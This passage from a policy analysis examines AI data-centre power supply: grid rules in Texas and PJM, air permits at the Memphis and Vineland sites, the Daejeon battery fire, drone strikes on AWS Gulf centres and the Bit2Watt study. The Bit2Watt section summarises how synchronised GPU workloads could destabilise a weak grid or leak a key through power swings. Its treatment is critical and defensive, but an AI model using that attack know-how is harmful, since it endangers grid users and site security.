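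Another difficulty is that the same reduction can be counted twice. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025) contains a proposal to let customers declare in advance that they are willing to reduce demand when reserves fall, so that utilities can correctly calculate their share of any blackout. If a utility planned to cut 100 MW by disconnecting a data centre that had already switched to its generators, demand on the grid would not fall, and the utility would have to find the 100 MW among its other customers at very short notice. A site that has already sold its flexibility in a market service raises the same problem, because ERCOT will have used that reduction before it orders the blackout.

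The order also has to reach someone who can act on it. ERCOT's order goes first to the utility and then to the site, where the landlord may own the generators and a tenant may control the computers. Night staff need to know in advance who can authorise the switch to backup power, and the site should have practised it under load.

Finally, ERCOT would need to control how quickly the sites leave the grid and return. If twenty 100 MW sites all disconnected at once when ordered, they would remove 2,000 MW of load, more than Virginia lost in 2024, from a much smaller grid. Even in a shortage, such a sudden drop could raise local voltage sharply, as it did in Virginia, and a simultaneous return could bring the shortage back. ERCOT would avoid both problems by moving the sites in small groups, provided it knew each site's location on the network and how fast its load could change.

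## On-site power plants and the public record, 2025 to 2026

Senate Bill 6 deals mainly with backup generators, but a growing number of AI sites run their own power plants every day. Marshall's figure of 30 percent of planned capacity suggests that many more will follow. Neighbours often learn more about these plants from air pollution regulators than from electricity regulators.

Developers build their own plants mainly to save time. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that under PJM's existing rules, a large data centre wanting full service would probably have to wait until every necessary grid upgrade was complete. Generating capacity is also short. PJM holds auctions in which power stations commit to be available in a later year. FERC (2026) noted in a June order that the auction for 2027/28 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM says the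 region needs.

Up to five authorities may deal with such a plant, and each knows different things about it.

| Authority | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The site's connection and the flow through its meter | How the plant behind the meter is performing |
| Grid operator | Plants that sell power or have asked to connect | Plants that serve only their own site |
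| FERC | The terms of interstate transmission and wholesale sales | Retail charges, which the states control |
| State utility commission | Retail rates and, in some states, permission to build | Plants that its state's law exempts |
| State or local air agency | The engines or turbines, their fuel and their permitted emissions | Whether the plant can keep the computers running |

### Why PJM's old rules failed for large sites

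PJM charges for its transmission network according to each customer's demand at the annual peak. Under its rules for behind-the-meter generation, a supplier could subtract whatever a customer's own generators were producing at that moment, with no upper limit. FERC accepted this in 2004 because it would encourage customers to use their generators when power was scarce.

Suppose an AI campus uses 350 MW and its own turbines supply all of it at the peak. Its net demand is zero, so it adds nothing to the transmission bill, and PJM does not plan lines or buy capacity for it. But PJM still has to supply the campus if the turbines fail. Other customers would then have paid for the lines and power stations that keep it running, and there might not be enough of either.

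FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings* (2025), issued on December 18, found these rules unjust and unreasonable for that reason. It also dealt with "co-located" sites, which connect on the power station's side of its link to the grid. PJM had no clear rules for them, and the utilities in its region had treated similar projects differently.

Some power companies argued that a co-located site should pay little or nothing for the grid if it draws no energy from it. FERC disagreed, because a plant synchronised with the grid uses it even when no net power flows in. The grid absorbs small, rapid changes in the computers' demand, and the site benefits from the power stations that would restart the network after a blackout. FERC therefore ordered charges for both services based on the site's total demand.

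### What happens when the plant fails

FERC told PJM to offer three new services to sites that can limit how much power they draw from the grid. In June 2026, FERC extended these services from co-located sites to sites with behind-the-meter generation and decided many of the details. The table applies the resulting rules to the 350 MW campus.

| Service | What PJM has to provide | If the turbines fail |
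|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Lines and capacity for the full 350 MW, less at most 50 MW for the site's own generation | The grid supplies the campus |
| Interim non-firm service | Supply when the grid has room, until upgrades for ordinary service are complete | The campus can draw power, but PJM cuts it before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | Lines and capacity for an agreed amount, such as 100 MW | The campus can draw 100 MW and must do without the other 250 MW |
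| Non-firm contract demand | Whatever the campus has reserved, which can be nothing, when the grid has room | The campus can draw only what it has reserved, and loses it early in an emergency |

A campus on the non-firm service could reserve power for an hour to a month while it repaired a turbine. This would help with planned maintenance but not with a turbine that trips without warning. In that case, a campus without backup generators would have to stop some of its computing at once.

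The services therefore depend on equipment that cuts the site's demand fast enough. PJM told FERC that such automatic schemes sometimes fail in practice. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), FERC decided that financial penalties might not be enough and required control or protection systems that PJM and the local transmission owner have approved. Any automatic protection scheme must have a complete duplicate, which guards against equipment failure but not necessarily against sabotage.

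The site must also send PJM enough data to monitor its power draw. It incurs a penalty for any hour in which it exceeds its limit during at least one five-minute interval. Five-minute intervals are a much better test of sudden disturbances than the hourly average NERC uses for its customer-side exclusion. PJM wanted to withdraw the service after the site failed to follow instructions once or its controls malfunctioned once. FERC allowed two, with a suspension of up to 120 days after the first malfunction.

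These rules come close to assurance only on how much power the site may draw. They set a limit and give PJM the data to check it and the authority to act if the site exceeds it. They do not require the turbines to be reliable, since a site that shuts down promptly when its turbines fail still complies.

The 50 MW limit on netting does not count on-site backup power, so it will not give PJM an inventory of diesel generators. Factories whose demand stops when their power plant stops, such as those that need its steam, can also be exempt, but an AI site would have difficulty qualifying.

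Much of this had not yet taken effect in late 2026. PJM had proposed to start the three services on June 1, 2029, and FERC had urged it to consider an earlier date. Existing users of the netting rules can keep using them until December 2028. A site that had a suitable contract by December 18, 2025 can keep using them until the contract ends, including any renewals it already provides for. PJM has said that even fuel and maintenance contracts might qualify, so the old problem could persist at some sites well into the 2030s.

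The new rules will give the public a little information. The owner of an existing power station that wants to supply a co-located site must give public notice and identify who will take transmission service for that site. National Law Review adds that PJM must propose an annual report on the new services, but most of the suggested figures are totals for each zone, so readers could not tell how often a particular campus lost its supply. An owner can also disconnect its power station and serve the data centre entirely off the grid, in which case none of these rules would apply.

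### The orders to six grid operators

In *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*, Beveridge & Diamond expected the December order to influence other regions. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The operators were PJM and those for the central United States, the southern plains, California, New England and New York. In the order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site and meets other conditions.

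The orders covered five subjects: how operators study applications, who pays, how they treat sites with their own generation, what they offer customers who can reduce demand, and how they study power plants built near large customers. None was a public register of on-site plants. PJM's order left out co-location because the earlier case already covered it. The law firm Linklaters notes that FERC did not impose a single national approach, and that the orders do not apply to ERCOT or to utilities outside the six regions.

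Each grid operator had to report by July 20 on how it would secure enough generation. Their plans differed widely. California's operator aimed to file its reforms on November 16, while New York's was working towards March 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Day Pitney.

Full replies were due on August 17, but operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days. Those that did had until November 15, according to RMI, an energy research non-profit. The main replies came in November, and Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five sets of proposals.

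FERC had already ruled on a separate PJM plan, apparently the one PJM had promised for early August to address generating capacity shortages. The plan would have let PJM cut supply to large customers that had not brought matching new generation to the grid. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that on October 9 FERC found that this power to cut supply intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The plan would have given developers another strong reason to pay for new power plants, on their own sites or elsewhere.

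In November, PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and power stations together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Interested parties had until about mid-December to comment, so these were still proposals in early December.

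### How running hours decide what a site must disclose

An air agency has authority over a power plant even if the plant never connects to the grid, because its exhaust leaves the site. In the United States, state and local agencies issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the minimum rules.

Federal rules define an emergency engine largely by how its owner uses it. It may run without a time limit in a real emergency, such as a power cut, and for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. The owner can use up to 50 of those 100 hours for other purposes but, apart from narrow exceptions for local grid problems, cannot use them to sell power or to reduce demand in return for payment. An engine that exceeds these limits has to meet the standards for non-emergency engines. For a new 3 MW diesel generator, those standards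 allow roughly a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as the emergency standards do. Owners generally have to fit an hour meter that cannot be reset, which provides good evidence of running time, but the readings usually stay on the site.

Regulators also have to classify the whole site as a major or minor source of pollution. The usual threshold for a major source is 100 US tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 10 tons of a single toxic chemical such as formaldehyde. Lower thresholds apply in smoggy areas. In areas with clean air, the threshold for the strictest review of new construction is usually 250 tons. A new major source has to use better pollution controls, and its permit goes through a fuller public process.

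Agencies base the classification on a site's potential rather than actual emissions. The EPA has long advised them to assume that an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year unless its permit sets a lower limit. The earlier 100 MW site has 34 diesel generators of 3 MW each. If each emits 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, about the federal limit for emergency engines of that size, then 500 hours at full load would produce roughly 360 tons, making the site a major source. If the operator accepted a limit of 100 hours, the total would fall to 72 tons, and in most areas the site would be a minor source.

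Such limits are legal and common, and they can reduce pollution. But when the operator promises to run the site's 34 engines less, the public may get much less information about them, even though the engines are the same. A limit on yearly tons also generally counts emissions from emergency use, which leaves the operator less room to help the grid in a shortage.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The EPA wants to make data centre pollution disclosure optional*, gives a different explanation of how large campuses remain minor sources. She writes that operators often split permits among individual generators so that no single unit crosses the threshold. Splitting permits should not work on its own, because federal rules add together the emissions from all the equipment that one company controls on the same or adjoining land. It may work better where a landlord, a tenant and an energy company each own some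 of the engines, or where a developer builds a campus in phases.

Stanciuc puts the total in Northern Virginia at about 10,500 diesel generators, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 GW. The two main clusters of data centres there have peak demands totalling only about 6.4 GW. That capacity is also more than three quarters of the Department of Energy's estimate of 35 GW of unused backup generation nationwide, which is hard to believe if both figures measure the same thing. Spare generators explain part of the gap between capacity and demand. If the Virginia figure comes from permits, it may also include engines not yet installed.

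The same caution applies to emissions. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, calculates that Amazon's minor-source permits in Northern Virginia allow up to 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which it compares with the emissions of a mid-sized coal plant. Backup engines that run for only a few dozen hours will emit far less than the permits allow.

### Memphis: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

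xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus site in Memphis in 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. It brought in portable gas turbines to make up the difference. The Shelby County Health Department, which is the local air agency, took the position that such turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than 364 days.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, published aerial photographs that showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. City officials said only 15 were in use, but thermal images taken soon afterwards suggested at least 33 were running. The application was the only official public document that listed the turbines, and it covered fewer than half of those in the photographs.

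In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW, valid until January 2027. The permit limited nitrogen oxides to about 87 tons a year and formaldehyde to about 9.8 tons, both just below the thresholds for a major source. To stay within the nitrogen oxide limit while running at full power all year, the turbines could emit only about 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour, which requires catalytic pollution controls. The permit at least gave residents definite limits to compare with the number of turbines and their emissions.

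### Vineland: 62 generators and no permit

In Vineland, New Jersey, there was no permit to compare with. DataOne is building an AI data centre there that could draw up to 350 MW. The centre is due to supply computing to Microsoft under a $17 billion deal with Nebius, a Dutch company.

State inspectors saw no generators when they visited a New Jersey data centre in December 2025. On July 29, 2026, they found 62 gas-fired generators there, according to *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026). About three weeks later, the non-profit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone beside the site and found at least 45 of them running. *New Jersey's largest data center accused of ‘violating federal law’* (Simon, 2026) describes generators the size of tractor-trailers, about a mile from two schools. The state told Floodlight that it had never issued permits for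 them.

Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) estimates the generators' total capacity at nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each. To run at full capacity all year and stay below 100 tons of nitrogen oxides, the generators would have to emit less than 0.09 grams per kilowatt-hour. A permit application would have shown whether they could do that, and neighbours could have read it before the generators arrived.

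On September 22 New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million, or about $17,000 per generator, the state's largest penalty against a data centre. The state gave the company 45 days to apply for and obtain permits or stop running the generators, which it could keep using in the meantime. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, had said that the company was violating federal law and should stop immediately. DataOne disagreed with the state's view of its "temporary" generators but said it would apply for the permits. It plans to replace the generators with fuel cells, for which it says it has approval (Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*).

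The inspectors knew about the generators before the drone flight, but local activists complained that the public learned of them only from the drone. An air permit is a useful public record when a company applies for one before it installs the equipment. In both Memphis and Vineland, the company prioritized speed, and outsiders needed aircraft to find out what it had built.

### The EPA's proposal to make disclosure optional

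In August 2026 the EPA proposed to weaken the public record of emissions from minor sources. Stanciuc reports that state agencies currently have to make these emissions public, and that the proposal would let state and local officials decide whether to do so. The proposal would cover many of the diesel generators at data centres. The current requirement remains until the EPA adopts a final rule.

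The change is meant to give states more discretion, which has some merit. States already issue the permits, and most minor sources are small businesses whose boilers attract little public interest. A state could spend less time on those businesses and still publish the files for large data centres.

But a state competing for data centres might choose not to. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club said the plan "opens the door to silence communities concerned about pollution". The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, made a broader complaint in September. *Data center backup power contributes to health risks* (Freedman, 2026) reports the group's view that federal actions are letting on-site generators release dangerous emissions with fewer checks.

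A threshold based on yearly emissions is a poor way to decide which data centres the public should know about. A limit on running hours would put the 100 MW site on the optional side, even though it would have just as many engines. Security is also not a convincing reason to withhold the basic facts. Anyone with a drone can count the generators, so keeping the permit secret would barely hinder a capable attacker and would mainly keep neighbours uninformed.

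### What a permit file shows

The contents vary between agencies, but a good file answers some of the questions an outsider would ask about a site's power supply.

| Question | What the permit file shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many generators are there, and how large? | The number and capacity that the operator has permission for | An inspection of the site |
| What fuel do they burn? | The type of fuel and often the rate of consumption | Fuel records |
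| How long may they run? | Limits on hours, fuel or emissions | Hour-meter readings, for how long they did run |
| Will they start and carry the load? | Almost nothing | Logs of tests under full load |
| Who can operate their controls remotely? | Nothing | Network settings and the results of an attempted break-in |
| Will fuel arrive in an emergency? | Rarely anything | Supply contracts and tank levels |

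Some permits require an exhaust test, which shows that an engine ran under load on a particular day, but not that 34 engines would start together if the grid failed or that the switchgear would connect them.

The gap in the public record on fuel is more serious for a plant that burns natural gas, because it may have no fuel tank. Gas customers can buy firm delivery, or pay less for a service that the pipeline company may interrupt when demand is high. Two campuses could have identical turbines and air permits, but only one might still have gas during a severe winter storm.

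## Attacks and accidents that tested the sites' defences, 2025 to 2026

Real emergencies show more about whether a site can keep running than air permits, which show almost nothing. Two recent emergencies put data centres out of action for months. In September 2025 a battery fire shut down hundreds of South Korean government services, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

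None of these was a frontier AI site. The South Korean centre ran ordinary government systems, and the Amazon sites provided cloud computing to businesses, banks and public bodies. But AI data centres use similar batteries, switchgear and cooling, so the same things could go wrong there.

### A fire in the backup batteries

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon housed 647 government information systems, according to Lee (2025) in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. It kept the lithium-ion batteries for its UPS in the computer rooms. After a fire at another South Korean data centre in 2022, the service recognised the danger and arranged to move the batteries to a basement. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a fire started while workers were dismantling the battery racks for the move.

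Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports the findings of the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection. The workers had not fully cut the power to the racks or properly insulated the cable ends, and the auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. The workers' firms were not registered for electrical construction. One of the two contractors had illegally passed its work to another company, which hired the workers. The data centre did not check who they were, even after the site manager reported that outside workers were coming.

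The batteries were also old. Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert* reports that LG Energy Solution made them in 2012 or 2013 and that their recommended life was ten years. Age may have made the fire more likely, but the auditor's account points mainly to how the firms did the work.

The fire burned for almost 22 hours, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*. It directly damaged 96 systems, but many more stopped working. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) counts 709 disrupted services, of which 450 were running again by October 23.

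The building recovered much faster than the services did. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems* reports that the fire destroyed all 384 UPS batteries but cooling was working again early on September 28. The services took 95 days to recover fully, until about the end of December. A requirement covering only power and cooling would have missed most of the outage.

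Poor planning caused some of the delay. The centre's emergency manual set no target recovery times, so staff began with the most heavily damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems in the highest priority class, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. Requiring the centre to set a target recovery time for each system and practise meeting it would probably have helped more than extra batteries.

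The service estimated its losses at 59.7 billion won. An analysis for the auditor put the total at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including costs to society. The second figure is nearly six times the first, which suggests that an operator deciding how much to spend on safety may consider only a small part of what an outage costs.

### The inspection that did not happen

Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the data centre. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official there refused because the server rooms were a security zone. Frontier AI sites could face the same conflict between security and fire safety, since the SL5 draft would restrict entry even more tightly. A site can meet both needs by clearing fire inspectors in advance or escorting them. It can reasonably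 limit what they publish, but if it keeps them out, nobody independent can check the batteries.

The inspection might not have prevented the fire, because the centre already knew that the batteries were in the wrong place and the removal work had not begun. A second fire in Daejeon shows the limits of inspections. It broke out at a commercial data centre run by Lotte Innovate a day after an emergency safety inspection, according to The Korea Daily's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon*. Officials suspected a UPS battery there too, but had not confirmed the cause.

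A more direct safeguard would be a rule barring work on batteries until a qualified person has confirmed in writing that the racks are disconnected. South Korea is moving in this direction. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* reports that on December 3, 2026, a science ministry committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data-centre equipment, as part of its disaster plan for 2027.

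The government also has plans for its own systems. The interior ministry is separating batteries from computer rooms, will set up disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and is preparing to close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026). *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports that the ministry wants the most important systems to recover within an hour of a disaster. Repairs after a fire like the one in Daejeon would take longer than that, so the target implies a second site with up-to-date data and computers ready to take over.

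### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On March 1, 2026, Amazon Web Services reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which led to a temporary power shutdown. The next day it attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it.

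AWS said that the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted power delivery and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting (The National, 2026). Full fuel tanks would have been little help, because generators cannot supply servers through broken switchgear and staff cannot safely switch on wet equipment. Staff may also need to turn the power off during a fire, as the emergency manual in Daejeon required. Generators that start automatically when the supply fails could then endanger firefighters, so the site also needs a reliable way to stop the generators.

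AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with separate power and network connections. A customer who keeps copies in several zones should be able to survive the loss of one. In September 2026, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (notice quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

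The outcome in Bahrain was worse. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there covered several zones and exceeded what multi-zone services were designed to withstand. AWS could not restore data held only in that region, so a customer who followed the usual advice and copied everything to a second zone could still have lost it. In March, AWS had mentioned damage at only one Bahrain site. Either the damage was wider than AWS first knew, or it got worse later.

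The requirement most likely to have saved the data is one to keep a recent copy in another region, outside the war zone. Simonovich and Beato point out, however, that spreading services across locations can conflict with rules on where data must stay, and can slow the service down. A bank that had to keep its records in Bahrain might have had no other AWS region it could legally use.

A frontier developer could keep a spare copy of its 2-terabyte model on a single drive. If a strike destroyed its only large training site, the model would survive, but the developer would have to find thousands of scarce accelerators elsewhere before it could continue training.

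Stronger buildings may help against small drones or debris. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), said that a data centre has few ways to protect itself from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Governments are responsible for air defence, so a security standard for operators should concentrate on where they build and how they restore service at another site.

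### Warnings about building controls

The fire and the drone strikes did not test defences against hacking of the cooling or power controls. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that an intruder in these systems could "essentially shut down all those computers", but the article does not name a data centre where this has happened. O'Brien's study for the Uptime Institute counted vulnerabilities in building-control products, not break-ins.

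The case for protecting these controls therefore rests mainly on how they work. A lack of published cases would not be very reassuring, because most American operators do not yet have to report cyber incidents to CISA and their audit reports are usually confidential. If an operator attributed an outage to a failed pump, outsiders would have no way to check whether it had begun with a stolen password.

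Simonovich and Beato recommend monitoring the power plant, backup power, cooling and physical access together. If someone enters a plant room at 3 a.m. and a pump's settings change ten minutes later, each event might look routine to the team responsible for that system, but together they would justify a check. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring, but the advice makes sense whoever supplies the equipment.

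Two official warnings suggest that attacks in general are becoming more frequent. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than older ones but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported that day.

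Neither warning is evidence that anyone has attacked a data centre's cooling. The British assessment is encouraging for operators with up-to-date systems, but less so for those with old building controllers that cannot take security patches. Those operators may have to put the controllers behind a separate, well-protected gateway, or replace them.

Accidents deserve at least as much attention as attacks. In October 2026, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reported new figures from an incident register. The number of data centres has also grown since 2024, so the risk at each one may have risen much less than the total number of incidents.

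### Bit2Watt: could a customer's computing disturb the power supply?

A customer who rents GPUs might also be able to disturb a site's power through the work they run, without breaking into any controls. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), a Zhejiang University study published in July, examined this possibility by testing how quickly a GPU's power draw can change and how a local grid with a lot of solar power would respond.

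Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters. Inverters lack the heavy spinning parts that help conventional power stations resist sudden changes, so their stability depends on their control software. Servers can also make the grid less stable because their power supplies are designed to draw constant power. If the voltage falls from 225 to 195 volts, they draw about 15 percent more current, which can pull the voltage down further. The effect is small on a strong grid, but it can make a disturbance grow on a weak local network.

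| Part of the study | What the researchers used | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GPU measurements | Six Nvidia models, released between 2017 and 2022 | Power draw could vary up to 6,000 times a second |
| Server room | About 100 GPUs supplied through a UPS | Voltage changes of more than 10 percent altered the power drawn by only about 1 percent |
| Inverter test | A small solar inverter | It was more sensitive to disturbances at certain high frequencies |
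| Small physical network | Six GPUs and household appliances, about 8 kW in total, with 40 percent of the power from simulated solar panels | The UPS drew a more distorted current |
| Computer simulation | A 1 MW local network with 1,000 GPUs under the attacker's control | With 90 percent inverter-based supply, distortion reached 46.8 percent and the network became unstable |

The 46.8 percent figure is total harmonic distortion, which compares current at unwanted frequencies with current at the grid's normal frequency. An international guideline recommends no more than 13 percent. The squares of the two currents add, so the total current would rise by about 10 percent and the heating of cables by about 22 percent. That could overheat equipment or trip its protection, but Ji and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that nearly half of the current would do no useful work.

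The simulated network's damping ratio fell to −0.27. A negative ratio means that oscillations grow until something limits them or disconnects. With only 200 GPUs under the attacker's control, the ratio was 0.46, which is positive, so oscillations would die away.

These are worst-case results. The simulation assumes that all 1,000 GPUs change their power at exactly the same moment, although Ji and colleagues acknowledge that perfect synchronisation is difficult and that timing errors weaken the effect. It also assumes that inverters supply most of the power. When inverters supplied only 10 percent, distortion was 19.6 percent, still above the guideline but far below the headline figure. The simulated network runs at 400 volts, whereas a large AI campus connects to the grid at more than 100,000 volts.

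As printed, the formula for the GPUs' combined power lets their demand swing between 250 kW and minus 150 kW. Negative demand would mean that the GPUs fed power back into the network, which they cannot do. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the simulation used a larger swing than real GPUs could produce.

The physical test gave a milder result than the simulation. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation, while the UPS converted some of it into slower fluctuations that passed upstream. Voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the recommended limit. The current was distorted, but the test did not reproduce the simulation's instability. The test is good evidence that computing can affect power equipment, but much weaker evidence that a customer could cause a blackout.

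The same caution applies to the study's largest simulation. In a model of the European grid, a disturbance equal to 2 percent of demand, which is several gigawatts there, led to the loss of about 81 percent of demand. The loss of 3,800 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia in July 2026 did not cause a similar collapse, though that was on a different and larger grid.

The study also found that changes in power draw could leak information. A nearby antenna picked up a 50-bit message without error at 100 bits a second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years to transmit, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. This supports the SL5 draft's requirement for shielded racks, at least for short secrets when an attacker can get close.

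A site that trains models only for its owner has no outside customers, so the scenario applies mainly to rented computing, or to a developer whose own training software has been compromised. Operators can watch for unusual, synchronised workloads, but ordinary power monitoring averages over periods too long to show fast changes in power. Ji and colleagues found that dedicated electrical sensors worked much better. They also recommend filters, batteries and supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very quickly.

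### Smoothing the power swings of ordinary training

Training can cause large power swings even without an attack. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait for one another's results, so their power demand rises and falls together. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have jointly studied these swings. Ji and colleagues summarise three of the companies' remedies: changes to the training software, power-smoothing features in the GPUs and energy storage in the racks.

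Grid operators have started to limit how fast a large site's demand may change. Song and colleagues give the limit as 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. Suppose a 100 MW site is using 60 MW for a training run that stops without warning. If the limit also covered sudden falls, the site in Alberta would have to spread the drop over six minutes and store or use up about 3 MWh. In Denmark, it would have to spread the drop over one minute and store or use up about 0.5 MWh.

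Using batteries to smooth a site's power demand conflicts with using them for backup. An operator wants its UPS batteries full in case the grid fails, but a full battery can't absorb surplus energy when a training run stops. The site needs separate storage for smoothing, or larger batteries that it keeps partly empty. Two sites with the same rated battery capacity could therefore have different amounts of energy available in an outage, and an assessor who read only the equipment label would miss the difference.

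Smoothing equipment is easier to justify than a defence aimed only at Bit2Watt, because a training site needs it every day. But it might not stop an attack, because equipment designed for the power swings of normal training may be too slow for variations that occur thousands of times a second. An operator that rents GPUs to strangers may therefore need filters as well.

### What backup power can and cannot do

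Backup power is a good answer to a loss of supply, but it is much less useful against the other dangers described here.

| Event | How much backup power helps | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | A great deal, if the generators start and fuel arrives | Tests under full load and firm fuel contracts |
| A fire starts in the batteries | It does not, because the backup system is the source of the fire | Batteries in a separate fire-resistant room, and checks before anyone works on them |
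| A strike destroys the site | Hardly at all | Data and computing capacity in another region |
| An intruder takes over shared controls | Very little, since the intruder may be able to stop the generators too | Separate networks and passwords, and staff who can run the equipment by hand |
| Computing causes rapid power swings | Partly, depending on the design of the UPS | Storage with room to spare, filters and faster monitoring |

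Extra backup batteries in a computer room can increase the fire risk because they add fuel. An operator can reduce that risk through site layout, so a requirement should specify separation as well as capacity.

Operators seem to practise recovery at another site less than any other protection. Bloomberg Government reports that real opportunities to rehearse moving work to another data centre have been rare. An operator could learn a lot from rehearsing the move once a year, with the main site switched off and only the usual night staff on duty.

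## What a combined requirement would ask an operator to prove

No single US authority asks an AI data centre to show both that it is secure and that its power supply will last. Several bodies ask for part of the evidence, and a worked example helps show which parts are missing.

### A 300 MW campus in Texas

Suppose a company connects a new 300 MW campus to the Texas grid in 2026 and uses it to train frontier models and serve them to the public. Three 50 MW gas turbines run all the time behind the meter and never export power. The grid supplies the other 150 MW, and the utility has agreed to provide standby service if the turbines fail. The company also owns 67 standby diesel generators of 3 MW each, about 200 MW in total.

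If only the grid fails, the turbines and diesels can supply about 350 MW, which is more than enough. If the grid fails while one turbine is down for repair, they can supply 301 MW, and a single diesel failing to start would leave the site 2 MW short. If each diesel fails to start one time in a hundred, as assumed earlier, at least one would fail in about half of such outages. A winter gas shortage could be much worse, because it might stop the turbines and cause grid blackouts at the same time. The diesels could then carry only two-thirds of the load.

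The table assumes that the company has no federal customers.

| Regime | Does it bind this campus? | What it requires | Who receives the evidence | What nobody checks under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 6 | Yes | Disclosure of backup generators, and running them or cutting load when ordered | The utility, then ERCOT | Whether the diesels start, and how long their fuel lasts |
| Air permits | Yes | Limits on emissions and often on running hours | The state air agency and, in part, the public | Whether the generators can carry the load |
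| NERC CIP | No, while the turbines export nothing and have standby service | Nothing | Nobody | Who can log in to the turbine controls |
| NERC's May 2026 alert | No, it went to utilities and grid operators | Nothing directly, but the utility may ask for data by contract | The utility | Fuel and cybersecurity |
| NERC's computational-load standards | Not yet | Data on how the site disconnects and returns, and fault recorders | Grid operators and NERC's auditors | Fuel and cybersecurity |
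| CIRCIA | Not until the final rule takes effect | Reports of cyber incidents | CISA | Accidental failures |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company offers its model in Europe | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission | Whether the service survives a power failure |
| Uptime, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Only by contract | Whatever falls within the chosen scope | Mainly customers | Anything outside that scope |
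| SL5 and NIST SP 800-239 drafts | No | Protection of computers and weights | Nobody outside the company | Whether the generators work |

ERCOT could also misread the company's disclosures. The diesels alone can serve 67 percent of demand, so they count as backup under Senate Bill 6. The turbines can serve exactly half, and might also count if having a device that blocks exports means they "cannot" export. ERCOT's records would then list 350 MW of backup, but an order to switch to backup could relieve the grid by at most 150 MW, because that is all the site takes from it.

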